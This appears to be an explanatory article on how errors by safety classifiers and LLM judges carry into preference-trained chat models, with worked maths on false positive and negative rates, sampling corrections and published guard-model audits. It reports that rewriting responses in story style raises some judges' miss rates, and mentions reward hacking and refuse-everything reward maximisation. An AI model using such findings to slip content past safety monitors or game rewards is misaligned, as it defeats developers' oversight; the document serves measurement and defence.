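# How safety-classifier errors carry over into models trained on classifier-labelled preferences

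## How a safety classifier comes to label preference pairs

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a model that continues text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations turns it into one that answers questions. Preference training usually follows. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, marks one response in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, and adjusts the model to favour responses like the chosen ones. When the aim is safety, the chosen response should be the one that does not help anyone do harm.

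Labelling tens of thousands of preference pairs by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often use a safety classifier, a model that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe. Some classifiers are guard models built only for this task, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Others, known as LLM judges, are general-purpose language models prompted with a safety policy and asked for a verdict or a score. Both kinds make mistakes, and their mistaken labels look the same as correct ones in the training data.

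### One prompt, from sampling to training

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a project that builds open Japanese and English language models, gives an unusually complete description of how preference pairs are labelled. For example, a user might ask which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The fine-tuned model writes four responses, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. Two might name the products and warn about the fumes, one might refuse, and one might explain how to make the gas on purpose. A judge model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gives each response a safety score from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, with ties broken at random.

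The LLM-jp team kept a safety pair only if the best response scored above 3 and the two scores differed by at least 1. It also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because a model can otherwise learn to prefer responses of a certain length. The team then trained on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), explained below. These made up only about 1,200 of the 154,561 pairs used for the smaller of the project's two models. The same judge scored the other pairs for helpfulness.

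A one-point gap is a low bar, because responses scored 5 and 4 may both be perfectly safe. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which presents a method for small safety updates, uses two filters to avoid such pairs and pairs whose chosen response is itself unsafe. It requires a wide gap in risk score and sets an absolute safety threshold for the chosen response. Both filters rely on the risk score, though, so a response that the scorer misjudges badly can still get through.

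Pairing is cruder when the guard model outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". Any response it labels safe can be paired as the chosen response with any response it labels unsafe, and a prompt yields no pair if all four of its responses get the same label.

Some developers do not take both responses in the pair from ordinary samples. For the small model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one was the SFT model's own response. Refusals written by people had low probability under the model, and training on them inflated its refusal rate and made it lose other skills. Refusals that the model itself generated, under a system prompt telling it to refuse, did not have these effects. In a design like this, the verdict on the prompt is the one that matters, because if the prompt did not deserve a refusal, the pair is wrong however good the refusal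 is.

### Wrong verdicts in both directions

"Positive" here always means "flagged as unsafe". The table follows 1,000 responses through an imaginary classifier.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Truly safe (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly unsafe responses that the classifier passes, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly unsafe responses that it flags, 1 − FNR, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly safe responses that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. The unsafe base rate, *u*, is the share of all responses in the batch that are truly unsafe, 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

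A developer needs to know the base rate of unsafe responses, as well as the FPR and FNR, to work out how many of the labels are wrong. In the table, 45 of the 125 flagged responses (36%) are safe. If half the responses were unsafe, the same classifier would flag 425, of which only 25 (about 6%) would be safe. The unsafe share of the responses it passes would rise from about 2% to about 17%.

"Truly unsafe" means unsafe under the policy the developer wants to enforce, and policies differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team with a third label, "controversial", for content whose safety depends on context or policy. A developer who counts controversial responses as unsafe will catch more unsafe responses but also flag more safe ones. Moving the threshold of a judge that outputs scores involves the same trade-off.

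### What training does with the labels

The usual mathematics assumes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), a number for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model turns rewards into choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability that one response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 2, that response has about an 88% chance.

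In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model, a network that returns one number per response, so that its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model, or policy, π then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drift: the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and the KL strength β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

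$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential of the reward divided by β, then divides by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one. If a passed response earns 1 and a flagged response earns 0, then with β = 0.5 the odds of any passed response against any flagged one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. With β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. The formula has no term for whether a response is actually safe, so the reward goes into the exponent whether the classifier's verdicts behind it are right or wrong.

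Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy also implies a reward, namely β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when the implied rewards go into the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is the DPO loss for a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*, averaged over all pairs:

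$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each ratio compares how probable a response is now with how probable it was at the start. Training raises the ratio for the chosen response relative to the ratio for the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the current model ranks opposite to the labels. The developer needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains implicitly, through the reference model. The LLM-jp team trained with β = 0.5.

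### Where the classifier enters

A classifier can label the DPO pairs directly, as in the cleaning-products example. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, used one to help select the chosen response in each pair. Their Egida dataset holds dangerous requests, many of them wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Two outside models, told to respond as harmlessly as possible, wrote candidate answers, and Llama-Guard-3-8B sorted these into safe and unsafe. The researchers reviewed the safe answers before using them as the chosen responses, a step that is the first to be dropped at larger scale. The rejected responses were unsafe answers from the model to be trained.

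In some pipelines, the labels are used to train a reward model, which then supplies the reward during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI trained the safety reward model for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The model learned to score single responses instead of comparing two. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) used a language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, to rate responses against individual safety rules. When asked for a number between 0 and 1, Llama nearly always gave 0, 0.5 or 1. To get a finer scale, the researchers instead asked whether the response followed the rule and took the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No". A reward model generalises from its labels, so a labelling mistake can affect the scores of responses that the classifier never labelled.

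The third option is to skip the reward model and use the classifier's verdict as the reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic and Google distilled AI preferences into reward models, while OpenAI used its safety grades directly in reinforcement learning. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu et al., 2024) describes the OpenAI method, which breaks a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a refusal uses judgemental language. A language model grades each proposition, and a fitted function turns the grades into a safety reward that is added to the ordinary helpfulness reward.

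OpenAI's later method, used for GPT-5, is simpler to state. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes giving each sampled response a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplying them. A safe response wrongly given *s* = 0 therefore scores zero however helpful it is, while a harmful one wrongly given *s* = 1 keeps its full helpfulness score.

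The Qwen team tried two rewards based on Qwen3Guard's labels. The first is 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise, with "controversial" counted as not safe. A model can get the maximum reward by refusing everything, so the team also built a hybrid reward that uses a helpfulness score from a separate model. The hybrid caps this score at −10 for responses labelled unsafe and at −5 for refusals, and leaves it unchanged for all other responses. A safe answer that Qwen3Guard wrongly flags as unsafe therefore gets at most −10, while a refusal can get up to −5.

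Academic groups have adopted the same arrangement. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, used GPT-4o as the judge, with one grading prompt that rewards refusing harmful requests and another that rewards real help with benign ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, used Qwen3Guard to produce a safety score and, only for harmless prompts that sound sensitive, a compliance score. Their reward therefore depends on a single classifier for both safety and usefulness.

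### Fixed pairs and fresh responses

Standard DPO is offline. The starting model writes the responses once, the classifier labels them once, and the pairs then stay fixed. The LLM-jp team trained on its pairs twice. A developer can check a sample of the pairs by hand before training starts, and the number of mistakes in the data does not grow during training.

Online training works on responses that the model writes as it changes. At each step the policy samples new responses, the classifier or reward model scores them, and the policy shifts towards those that scored well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) judges each response against the reward that a second network, the critic, had predicted. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI used for R1, needs no critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, 16 in R1's case, and computes an advantage for each:

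$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If all 16 responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, as Liu and colleagues show in a short proof. Suppose instead that all 16 are safe, the reward is 1 or 0, and the classifier wrongly flags one. That response gets an advantage of about −3.9 and the other fifteen get about +0.26 each, so one error creates a training signal where there should be none. To save computing time, developers often discard prompts beforehand if their responses all get the same reward. The Qwen team, for example, dropped prompts whose eight trial responses were all safe or all unsafe. If the filter uses the classifier's own verdicts, a prompt whose responses are in fact all safe or all unsafe stays in only if the classifier misjudged at least one of them.

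Over repeated training steps, a behaviour can become more or less common. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts this process with an equation borrowed from population genetics. The log-odds of a behaviour change at a rate proportional to *g*·π(1 − π). Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and *g* is its lead in reward over the alternatives, in standard deviations. The behaviour spreads when *g* is above zero, shrinks when it is below zero, and stays where fine-tuning left it when *g* is near zero. From measurements at the very start of training, Reflection could predict whether a given misbehaviour would grow or fade under different reward functions. Because *g* is based on measured reward, a behaviour that the judge favours by mistake spreads like any other. As it spreads, the mix of responses also moves away from the one on which the developer first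 measured the classifier's error rates. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without getting better.

How much harm a given error rate does in either setting depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is truly safe. An LLM judge's errors are nearly random when it calls the same borderline response safe on one reading and unsafe on the next. Averaging several readings reduces such errors, and DeepSeek-AI did this for its helpfulness data, asking the judge about each pair four times. A systematic error depends on some feature of the response or prompt, such as subject, dialect or style, and recurs whenever that feature is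 present. In the Qwen team's tests, the guard model WildGuard-7B reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken flags, with 100 as perfect) of 74.5 on English responses and 44.4 on Arabic ones. If WildGuard mislabelled an Arabic response, asking it four times would mostly repeat the mistake, and the same mistake would appear in every similar Arabic pair used to train a model.

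## Measuring the classifier's error rates on the responses it will label

A developer can better estimate a guard model's FPR and FNR by having people check a sample of the responses it is about to label than by copying the rates from a technical report. The published rates come from responses that other models wrote to other prompts, so they may not carry over.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should match the training data in everything that could affect a verdict: the prompts, the model that writes the responses, the sampling temperature, and the classifier's instructions and threshold. If the classifier's verdict on a prompt determines which pairs are created, as with the Index team's refusals, reviewers need to check the prompts too. Reviewers label each item under the developer's policy, without seeing the classifier's verdict. Comparing their labels with the classifier's verdicts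 gives the FPR and FNR.

Sometimes a judge gives no verdict. In *GuardReasoner*, a paper on a guard model that reasons before it answers, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial models to classify potentially harmful text, and the models declined between 25% and 46% of the requests. The researchers counted each refusal as a flag. If a training pipeline does the same, every safe response that the judge declines to assess is a false positive, and the measured false-positive rate has to include it.

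Measuring the classifier's error rates requires checking unflagged responses as well as flagged ones. In the earlier table of 1,000 responses, reviewers who checked only the 125 flagged responses would find 80 unsafe and 45 safe. They could calculate the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, which is 64%. They could not calculate the FNR, because the 20 missed responses are among the 875 they did not check, or the FPR, because most of the safe responses are also among those 875.

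A simple random sample avoids the problem but wastes labels. If 10% of responses are unsafe, people must read about 3,000 to find 300 unsafe ones. To reduce the labelling, people usually check flagged responses at a higher rate and then weight the results. Suppose the same classifier labels 100,000 responses and people check 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
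| Responses in the batch | 12,500 | 87,500 |
| Checked by people | 500 | 500 |
| Found to be unsafe | 320 | 11 |
| Batch responses per checked response | 25 | 175 |
| Estimated unsafe responses in the batch | 8,000 | 1,925 |

Pooling the raw counts would give an FNR of 11 out of 331, or 3%. With the weights, it is 1,925 out of 9,925, or 19%, close to the true 20%. The raw counts would overstate the FPR, giving 27% compared with 5% with the weights.

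Medical statisticians call this distortion verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan that finds something abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find disease in 50, but they biopsy only 40 of the other 400 and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan seems to catch 91% of cases. Weighting the biopsy results to represent all 500 patients lowers that estimate to 57%.

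Their main point is that weighting does not make an estimate reliable when the sample contains very few misses. The corrected figure would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two diseased patients, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. The classifier example has the same weakness, because each miss represents 175 responses. Eleven misses in 500 are compatible with an FNR anywhere from about 11% to 30%, so most of any extra labelling should go to passed responses. Reviewers must also draw those responses at random, because the correct weights are unknown if they pick the ones that look suspicious.

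### How many labels are enough

Suppose people have found 300 truly unsafe responses in a simple random sample, and the classifier passed 60 of them. The estimated FNR is 20%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{300}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.045$$

The true rate is therefore plausibly between 15.5% and 24.5%. The width of this interval depends on the number of unsafe responses, not the size of the whole sample. Halving the interval would take four times as many, or 1,200. With only 30 unsafe responses, the same 20% estimate would have a margin of about 14 points.

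The formula fails when the classifier misses nothing, because it then gives an interval of zero width. As a rule of thumb, if the classifier misses none of *n* unsafe responses, its true FNR could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or about 3% for 100 responses. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a paper on evaluating interactive language models, handles such cases by drawing the error rates from a probability distribution instead of treating an observed zero as the true rate. It then carries that uncertainty into every figure that depends on the error rates.

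### From error rates to the unsafe base rate

The base rate *u* differs from batch to batch, and nobody wants to label a new sample each time. The classifier's own output contains the information needed to estimate it. Flags come from unsafe responses that the classifier catches and from safe ones that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{share flagged} = u(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-u)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + u\,(1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR})$$

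*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the base rate, which gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}$$

The classifier in the example flags 12.5% of responses. Subtracting the FPR of 5% leaves 7.5%, and dividing that by *J*, which is 0.75, gives a base rate of 10%. *J* is the part of the classifier's signal that remains after random error. If 42.5% of responses in a batch from riskier prompts were flagged, the same calculation would give a base rate of 50%.

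Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how uncertain the estimate is. In the terms used here, with *n* responses in the batch and *m* human-checked responses of each kind, the variance is about

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-u)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_{\text{safe}}} + u^2\,\frac{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}{m_{\text{unsafe}}}\right]$$

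where *f* is the share flagged. With 100,000 responses in the batch and 300 checked responses of each kind, the example gives a base rate of 10% plus or minus 3 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the FPR, because safe responses make up 90% of the batch. Checking 1,200 safe responses instead of 300 would cut the margin to 1.6 points. Labels spent on unsafe responses improve the FNR but do little for the base rate, so a developer who wants both has to budget for both.

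When all the human labels come from the batch being measured, a plain count of those labels may be better than a corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a plain human count with the same number of labels. The correction is useful when one checked sample serves many batches, because it stays valid as the base rate changes, provided that the FPR and FNR stay the same. Precision can't be reused across batches like this because it changes with the base rate.

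That proviso is a strong one, especially when *J* is small. A poor classifier with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 50% has a *J* of 0.2, and it flags 32% of responses when the true base rate is 10%. A developer who believed that the FPR was 32% would estimate the base rate as zero. The formula can also give a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to a classifier that matched similar review comments, and set negative estimates to zero. It also assumed that error rates measured on 164 pairs held for all 65,704.

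Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption directly by having the same judge mark biology answers from two models. Its *J* was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge was assessing correctness rather than safety, but nothing suggests that safety judges avoid this problem. If a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover a defect rate from its output. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report that the automatic quality check on a food-ordering assistant flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects.

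### What current guards and judges achieve

Published figures are still a guide to what a developer should expect. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, ran five guards on WildGuardTest, which contains 282 harmful responses. The guards caught between 64.9% and 75.5% of them, an FNR of roughly 25% to 35%. Their combined scores imply that 13% to 23% of their flags were wrong. Safe responses outnumber harmful ones by about five to one, so the FPR was only around 2% to 4%. With only 282 harmful responses, each recall figure has a margin of about five points, so the order of the middle-ranked guards means little.

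*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports very different error rates on a set of 100 responses, half of them unsafe. WildGuard missed one in 50 harmful responses in this set, compared with a third in the study by Feng and colleagues. Eiras and colleagues point out that some of the judges may have been trained on this data or something close to it.

They then had a language model rewrite the responses in other styles while keeping the content. A human annotator labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The judges' labels were less consistent, especially when the rewrite read like a story.

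| Judge | FNR, original | FNR, story style | FPR, original | FPR, story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier's FNR rose by 24 percentage points, although the content of the responses did not change. With 50 responses of each kind, one response moves a rate by two points, so the small changes in the table may be noise. WildGuard's two error rates moved in opposite directions and *J* fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, much as would happen if its threshold were raised. A bullet-point style had little effect on any of the judges. Some guards are also more likely to label a response safe if it contains refusal language.

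Many papers report only the F1 score, which does not determine either error rate and changes with the base rate. With the same FPR and FNR, the example classifier has an F1 of 71 when 10% of responses are unsafe and 86 when half are. F1 scores on WildGuardTest are therefore hard to compare with those in *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where 45% of the final responses are unsafe. On those responses, 18 guards scored from 35 to 86. The reference labels there come mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so a guard that makes the same mistakes as the majority is marked correct.

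A classifier's error rates on prompts are no substitute for its error rates on responses. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning* (2026) reports an FPR of 9% and an FNR of 3% for its guard on one set of jailbreak prompts, and an FPR of 4% on a set designed to test for mistaken flags. These good results would matter to a developer who builds preference pairs from prompt verdicts, but they are little help in estimating how often the guard would miss a harmful paragraph in a long answer.

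*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges on responses to jailbreak attempts, reports the worst results. The researchers prompted four open models in five ways and screened the output with a judge called StrongREJECT. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful, and agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful.

Next, the researchers gave four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It also varied with the model that wrote the responses. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. A different threshold would not have helped much, since one judge's scores barely separated harmful from harmless responses at any threshold. Having the judges vote would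 not have helped much either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

The audit is good evidence that a flag on a jailbreak response can be very weak evidence of harm, and that a second judge may not be able to tell which flags are false. It cannot give StrongREJECT's FNR, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed. It also cannot give an FPR for ordinary use. Most attempts ended in plain refusals or irrelevant text, which judges usually get right, and the screening removed nearly all of these. The four other judges therefore scored "near chance" on a set of hard cases. This design does not support the paper's broader claim that safety judges are on average little better than a coin toss in adversarial testing.

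Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that looks for usable information would label those responses differently without misreading them.

### Rates for each kind of response

A single FPR can hide large differences between subjects. If a classifier wrongly flags 23% of safe responses on a subject that makes up a tenth of the safe responses, and 3% on the rest, its overall FPR is 5%. That average would mislead anyone who used it to judge the training data on that subject. The developer can only find systematic errors by computing the rates separately for the groups in which they might occur.

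The obvious first way to divide the error rates is by harm category. In the food-ordering study, reviewers confirmed 30 recurring problems, and half were of types for which the automatic judge had no scoring category, including allergy safety. A safety classifier is likewise likely to miss a kind of harm that its written policy leaves out, even if its average error rate is low.

Each language needs its own error rates because it is hard to guess which language a classifier will do better in. WildGuard did much worse in Arabic than in English, but Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards and found that all except Llama Guard 4 scored higher on Chinese responses than on English ones.

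Dialect is a well-documented source of false positives. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. A second group found racial bias in all the classifiers it trained on five Twitter datasets. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues found a similar problem in the reward models used in preference training, which agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American Language than on mainstream American English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. Chat models seldom write in dialect unprompted, so a random sample of responses may contain too little of it to measure the classifier's error rate on dialect. The developer may have to collect prompts that call for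 it.

The classifier's error rates need to be measured separately for each response style and source model, even when one batch mixes responses from several models. Training also changes the model, so the error rates on its responses need to be measured again afterwards.

Measuring error rates separately for each group requires more labels. Ten harm categories with 300 unsafe responses each require 3,000 unsafe responses, and developers will need to oversample rare categories to get enough. Fixing the groups in advance helps because, among 20 groups with identical true rates, about one will fall outside its 95% interval by chance, and a developer searching for the worst group could mistake that result for a real difference.

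### When the human labels are wrong

So far we have treated the human labels as correct. For *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers label answers from a small chat model as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, with more than three labels per answer on average. The workers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. If they had labelled at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about 51% of the time. They agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 60.91% of the time.

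If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, agreement of 81.68% implies that each is wrong about 10% of the time. A majority vote of three such annotators would be wrong about 3% of the time, which is enough to distort a classifier's measured FNR when few responses are unsafe. For example, if 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, the vote correctly marks 97 of them as unsafe but also wrongly marks 27 of the 900 safe ones as unsafe. A classifier that makes no mistakes would pass those 27, so it would appear to miss 27 of 124 unsafe responses, an FNR of 22%. With a single annotator, the apparent FNR would be 50%.

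Annotator errors may therefore account for part of an estimated FNR of 20% or 30%, including in some of the published figures above. Having a second, more careful reviewer recheck the responses that annotators called unsafe and the classifier passed would correct for this.

Liu and colleagues did something similar for their guard, GuardReasoner. They asked three annotators to relabel cases in which it disagreed with the labels of existing test sets. On the corrected labels, the F1 score of the largest version on harmful responses rose from 81.2 to 87.0, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 65.0 to 66.9. The original labels clearly contained mistakes, but the size of GuardReasoner's gain is suspect. The annotators saw its verdict and explanation, which may have swayed them, and they reviewed only cases that had been scored as its errors. Where a wrong label matched GuardReasoner's verdict, the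 label went uncorrected and the verdict still counted as a success. A fairer check would hide the verdicts and include a random sample of the cases in which the label and the classifier agree.

Rechecking labels does not remove a bias that the reviewers share. The 2026 review of moderation research also reports that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect, and that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If a classifier is trained on such labels and then tested against more of them, its FPR on dialect will appear low. Reviewers who know the dialect or language are the best protection against this bias.

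Some disagreements over whether a response is safe have no right answer because the policy does not settle the case. Forcing these responses into "safe" or "unsafe" makes the error rates look more exact than they are. The developer can keep them as a separate group and compute the FPR and FNR twice, once counting the whole group as safe and once counting it as unsafe.

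## From wrong verdicts on responses to wrong preference pairs

The FPR and FNR describe verdicts on single responses, but DPO trains on pairs. A classifier with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20% ranks an unsafe response above a safe one in very few pairs. However, in a third of the pairs in a preference dataset, both responses can be safe and one wrongly rejected.

### Four kinds of pair

In the simplest pipeline, the model writes two responses to each prompt and the classifier judges each separately. The developer keeps the pair only if the classifier flags exactly one response, then labels the unflagged response as chosen and the flagged one as rejected. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to a dataset with two labelled responses per prompt, to get training data for a model that rewrites harmful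 answers.

Assume for now that every response has the same probability *u* of being unsafe, and that the classifier's errors are random, so a mistake on one response doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the other. The chance that a prompt gets one safe and one unsafe response is 2*u*(1−*u*), where the 2 counts the two possible orders. If the classifier judges both correctly, the preference pair is correct. If it judges both wrongly, the pair is flipped, with the unsafe response chosen. If it judges only one wrongly, both responses get the same verdict and the developer drops them.

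Two safe responses should never become a pair, but they do if the classifier mistakenly flags only one of them. Two unsafe responses become a pair if the classifier misses exactly one. Both are spurious pairs because the two responses do not differ in safety.

The table shows what the example classifier, with its FPR of 5% and FNR of 20%, produces from 10,000 prompts.

| Kind of pair | Probability per prompt | *u* = 10% | *u* = 50% |
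|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2*u*(1−*u*)(1−FPR)(1−FNR) | 1,368 (62.5%) | 3,800 (77.7%) |
| Flipped | 2*u*(1−*u*) · FPR · FNR | 18 (0.8%) | 50 (1.0%) |
| Both safe | 2(1−*u*)² · FPR(1−FPR) | 770 (35.2%) | 238 (4.9%) |
| Both unsafe | 2*u*² · FNR(1−FNR) | 32 (1.5%) | 800 (16.4%) |
| All kept pairs | | 2,188 | 4,888 |

Flips are rare because they take two mistakes in the same pair, while a spurious pair takes only one. Among kept pairs that really do contain one safe and one unsafe response, the flip rate is

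$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{FPR}\cdot\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}\cdot\text{FNR} + (1-\text{FPR})(1-\text{FNR})} = \frac{0.01}{0.77} \approx 1.3\%$$

The base rate cancels out, so this classifier's flip rate is 1.3% on any batch. A developer who checks only for reversed labels would find little wrong with either dataset in the table, although 37% of the pairs in the first and 21% in the second are spurious.

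Human preferences can show a similar pattern. In 5,162 clinical comparisons that *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses, the preferred answer was rated no safer than the rejected one in 46.0% of cases, including 4.0% where it was rated less safe. The cause is different, because people voting for the better answer were considering more than safety. But with either source of preferences, counting only the reversals would miss most of the pairs that don't train a model to prefer safer answers.

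If a developer samples more than two responses per prompt and pairs one passed response with one flagged response at random, the four percentages in the table stay the same and only the number of pairs grows. At a base rate of 10%, the share of prompts that yield a pair rises from 22% with two responses to 41% with four. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a matching result for systems that submit a random answer from those a checker accepts. Extra samples make the checker more likely to accept at least one answer, but the success rate cannot rise above the share of accepted answers that are correct.

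Campbell and colleagues instead kept every pairing of a safe response with an unsafe one in a second dataset, BeaverTails, where some prompts have six responses. This does not change the expected percentages either, but the wrong pairs come in clusters. If all six responses are safe and a labeller marks one as unsafe, that mistake creates five spurious pairs, each with the mislabelled response as the rejected one.

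### The base rate decides which mistake dominates

A quicker calculation gives the same percentages. Under the assumptions so far, the chosen response is a random draw from everything the classifier passed, and the rejected response is a random draw from everything it flagged. The unsafe share among chosen responses is therefore the probability that a passed response is unsafe, which is 2.3% at the lower base rate and 17.4% at the higher one. The safe share among rejected responses is the probability that a flagged response is safe, or one minus the classifier's precision, which is 36% at the lower base rate and 5.9% at the higher one.

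Multiplying these shares gives the table. For example, at a base rate of 10%, 97.7% of chosen responses and 36% of rejected responses are safe, so both responses are safe in 35.2% of pairs. A developer who has checked random samples of passed and flagged responses from the batch can do this calculation without working out the FPR or FNR.

At low base rates of unsafe responses, the main problem is safe responses on the rejected side, and at high base rates it is unsafe responses on the chosen side. For the example classifier, the two kinds of spurious pair are equally common when about 35% of responses are unsafe. The share of correct pairs also peaks at this base rate, at 80.5%, so no choice of prompts can raise it further while the assumptions hold.

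Real batches fall on both sides of the crossover. The prompts in BeaverTails were deliberately provocative, and Ji and colleagues report that 55% to 57% of the answers were unsafe. At 55%, the example classifier would produce 19% both-unsafe pairs and 4% both-safe pairs.

Newer models write far fewer unsafe responses. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models about 6,000 prompts, half of them labelled malicious. An LLM judge classified 3.66% of the responses as harmful, and the rate ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for one Gemma model. At a rate of 3.66%, both responses would be safe in 62% of the example classifier's pairs, and only 38% of the pairs would be correct.

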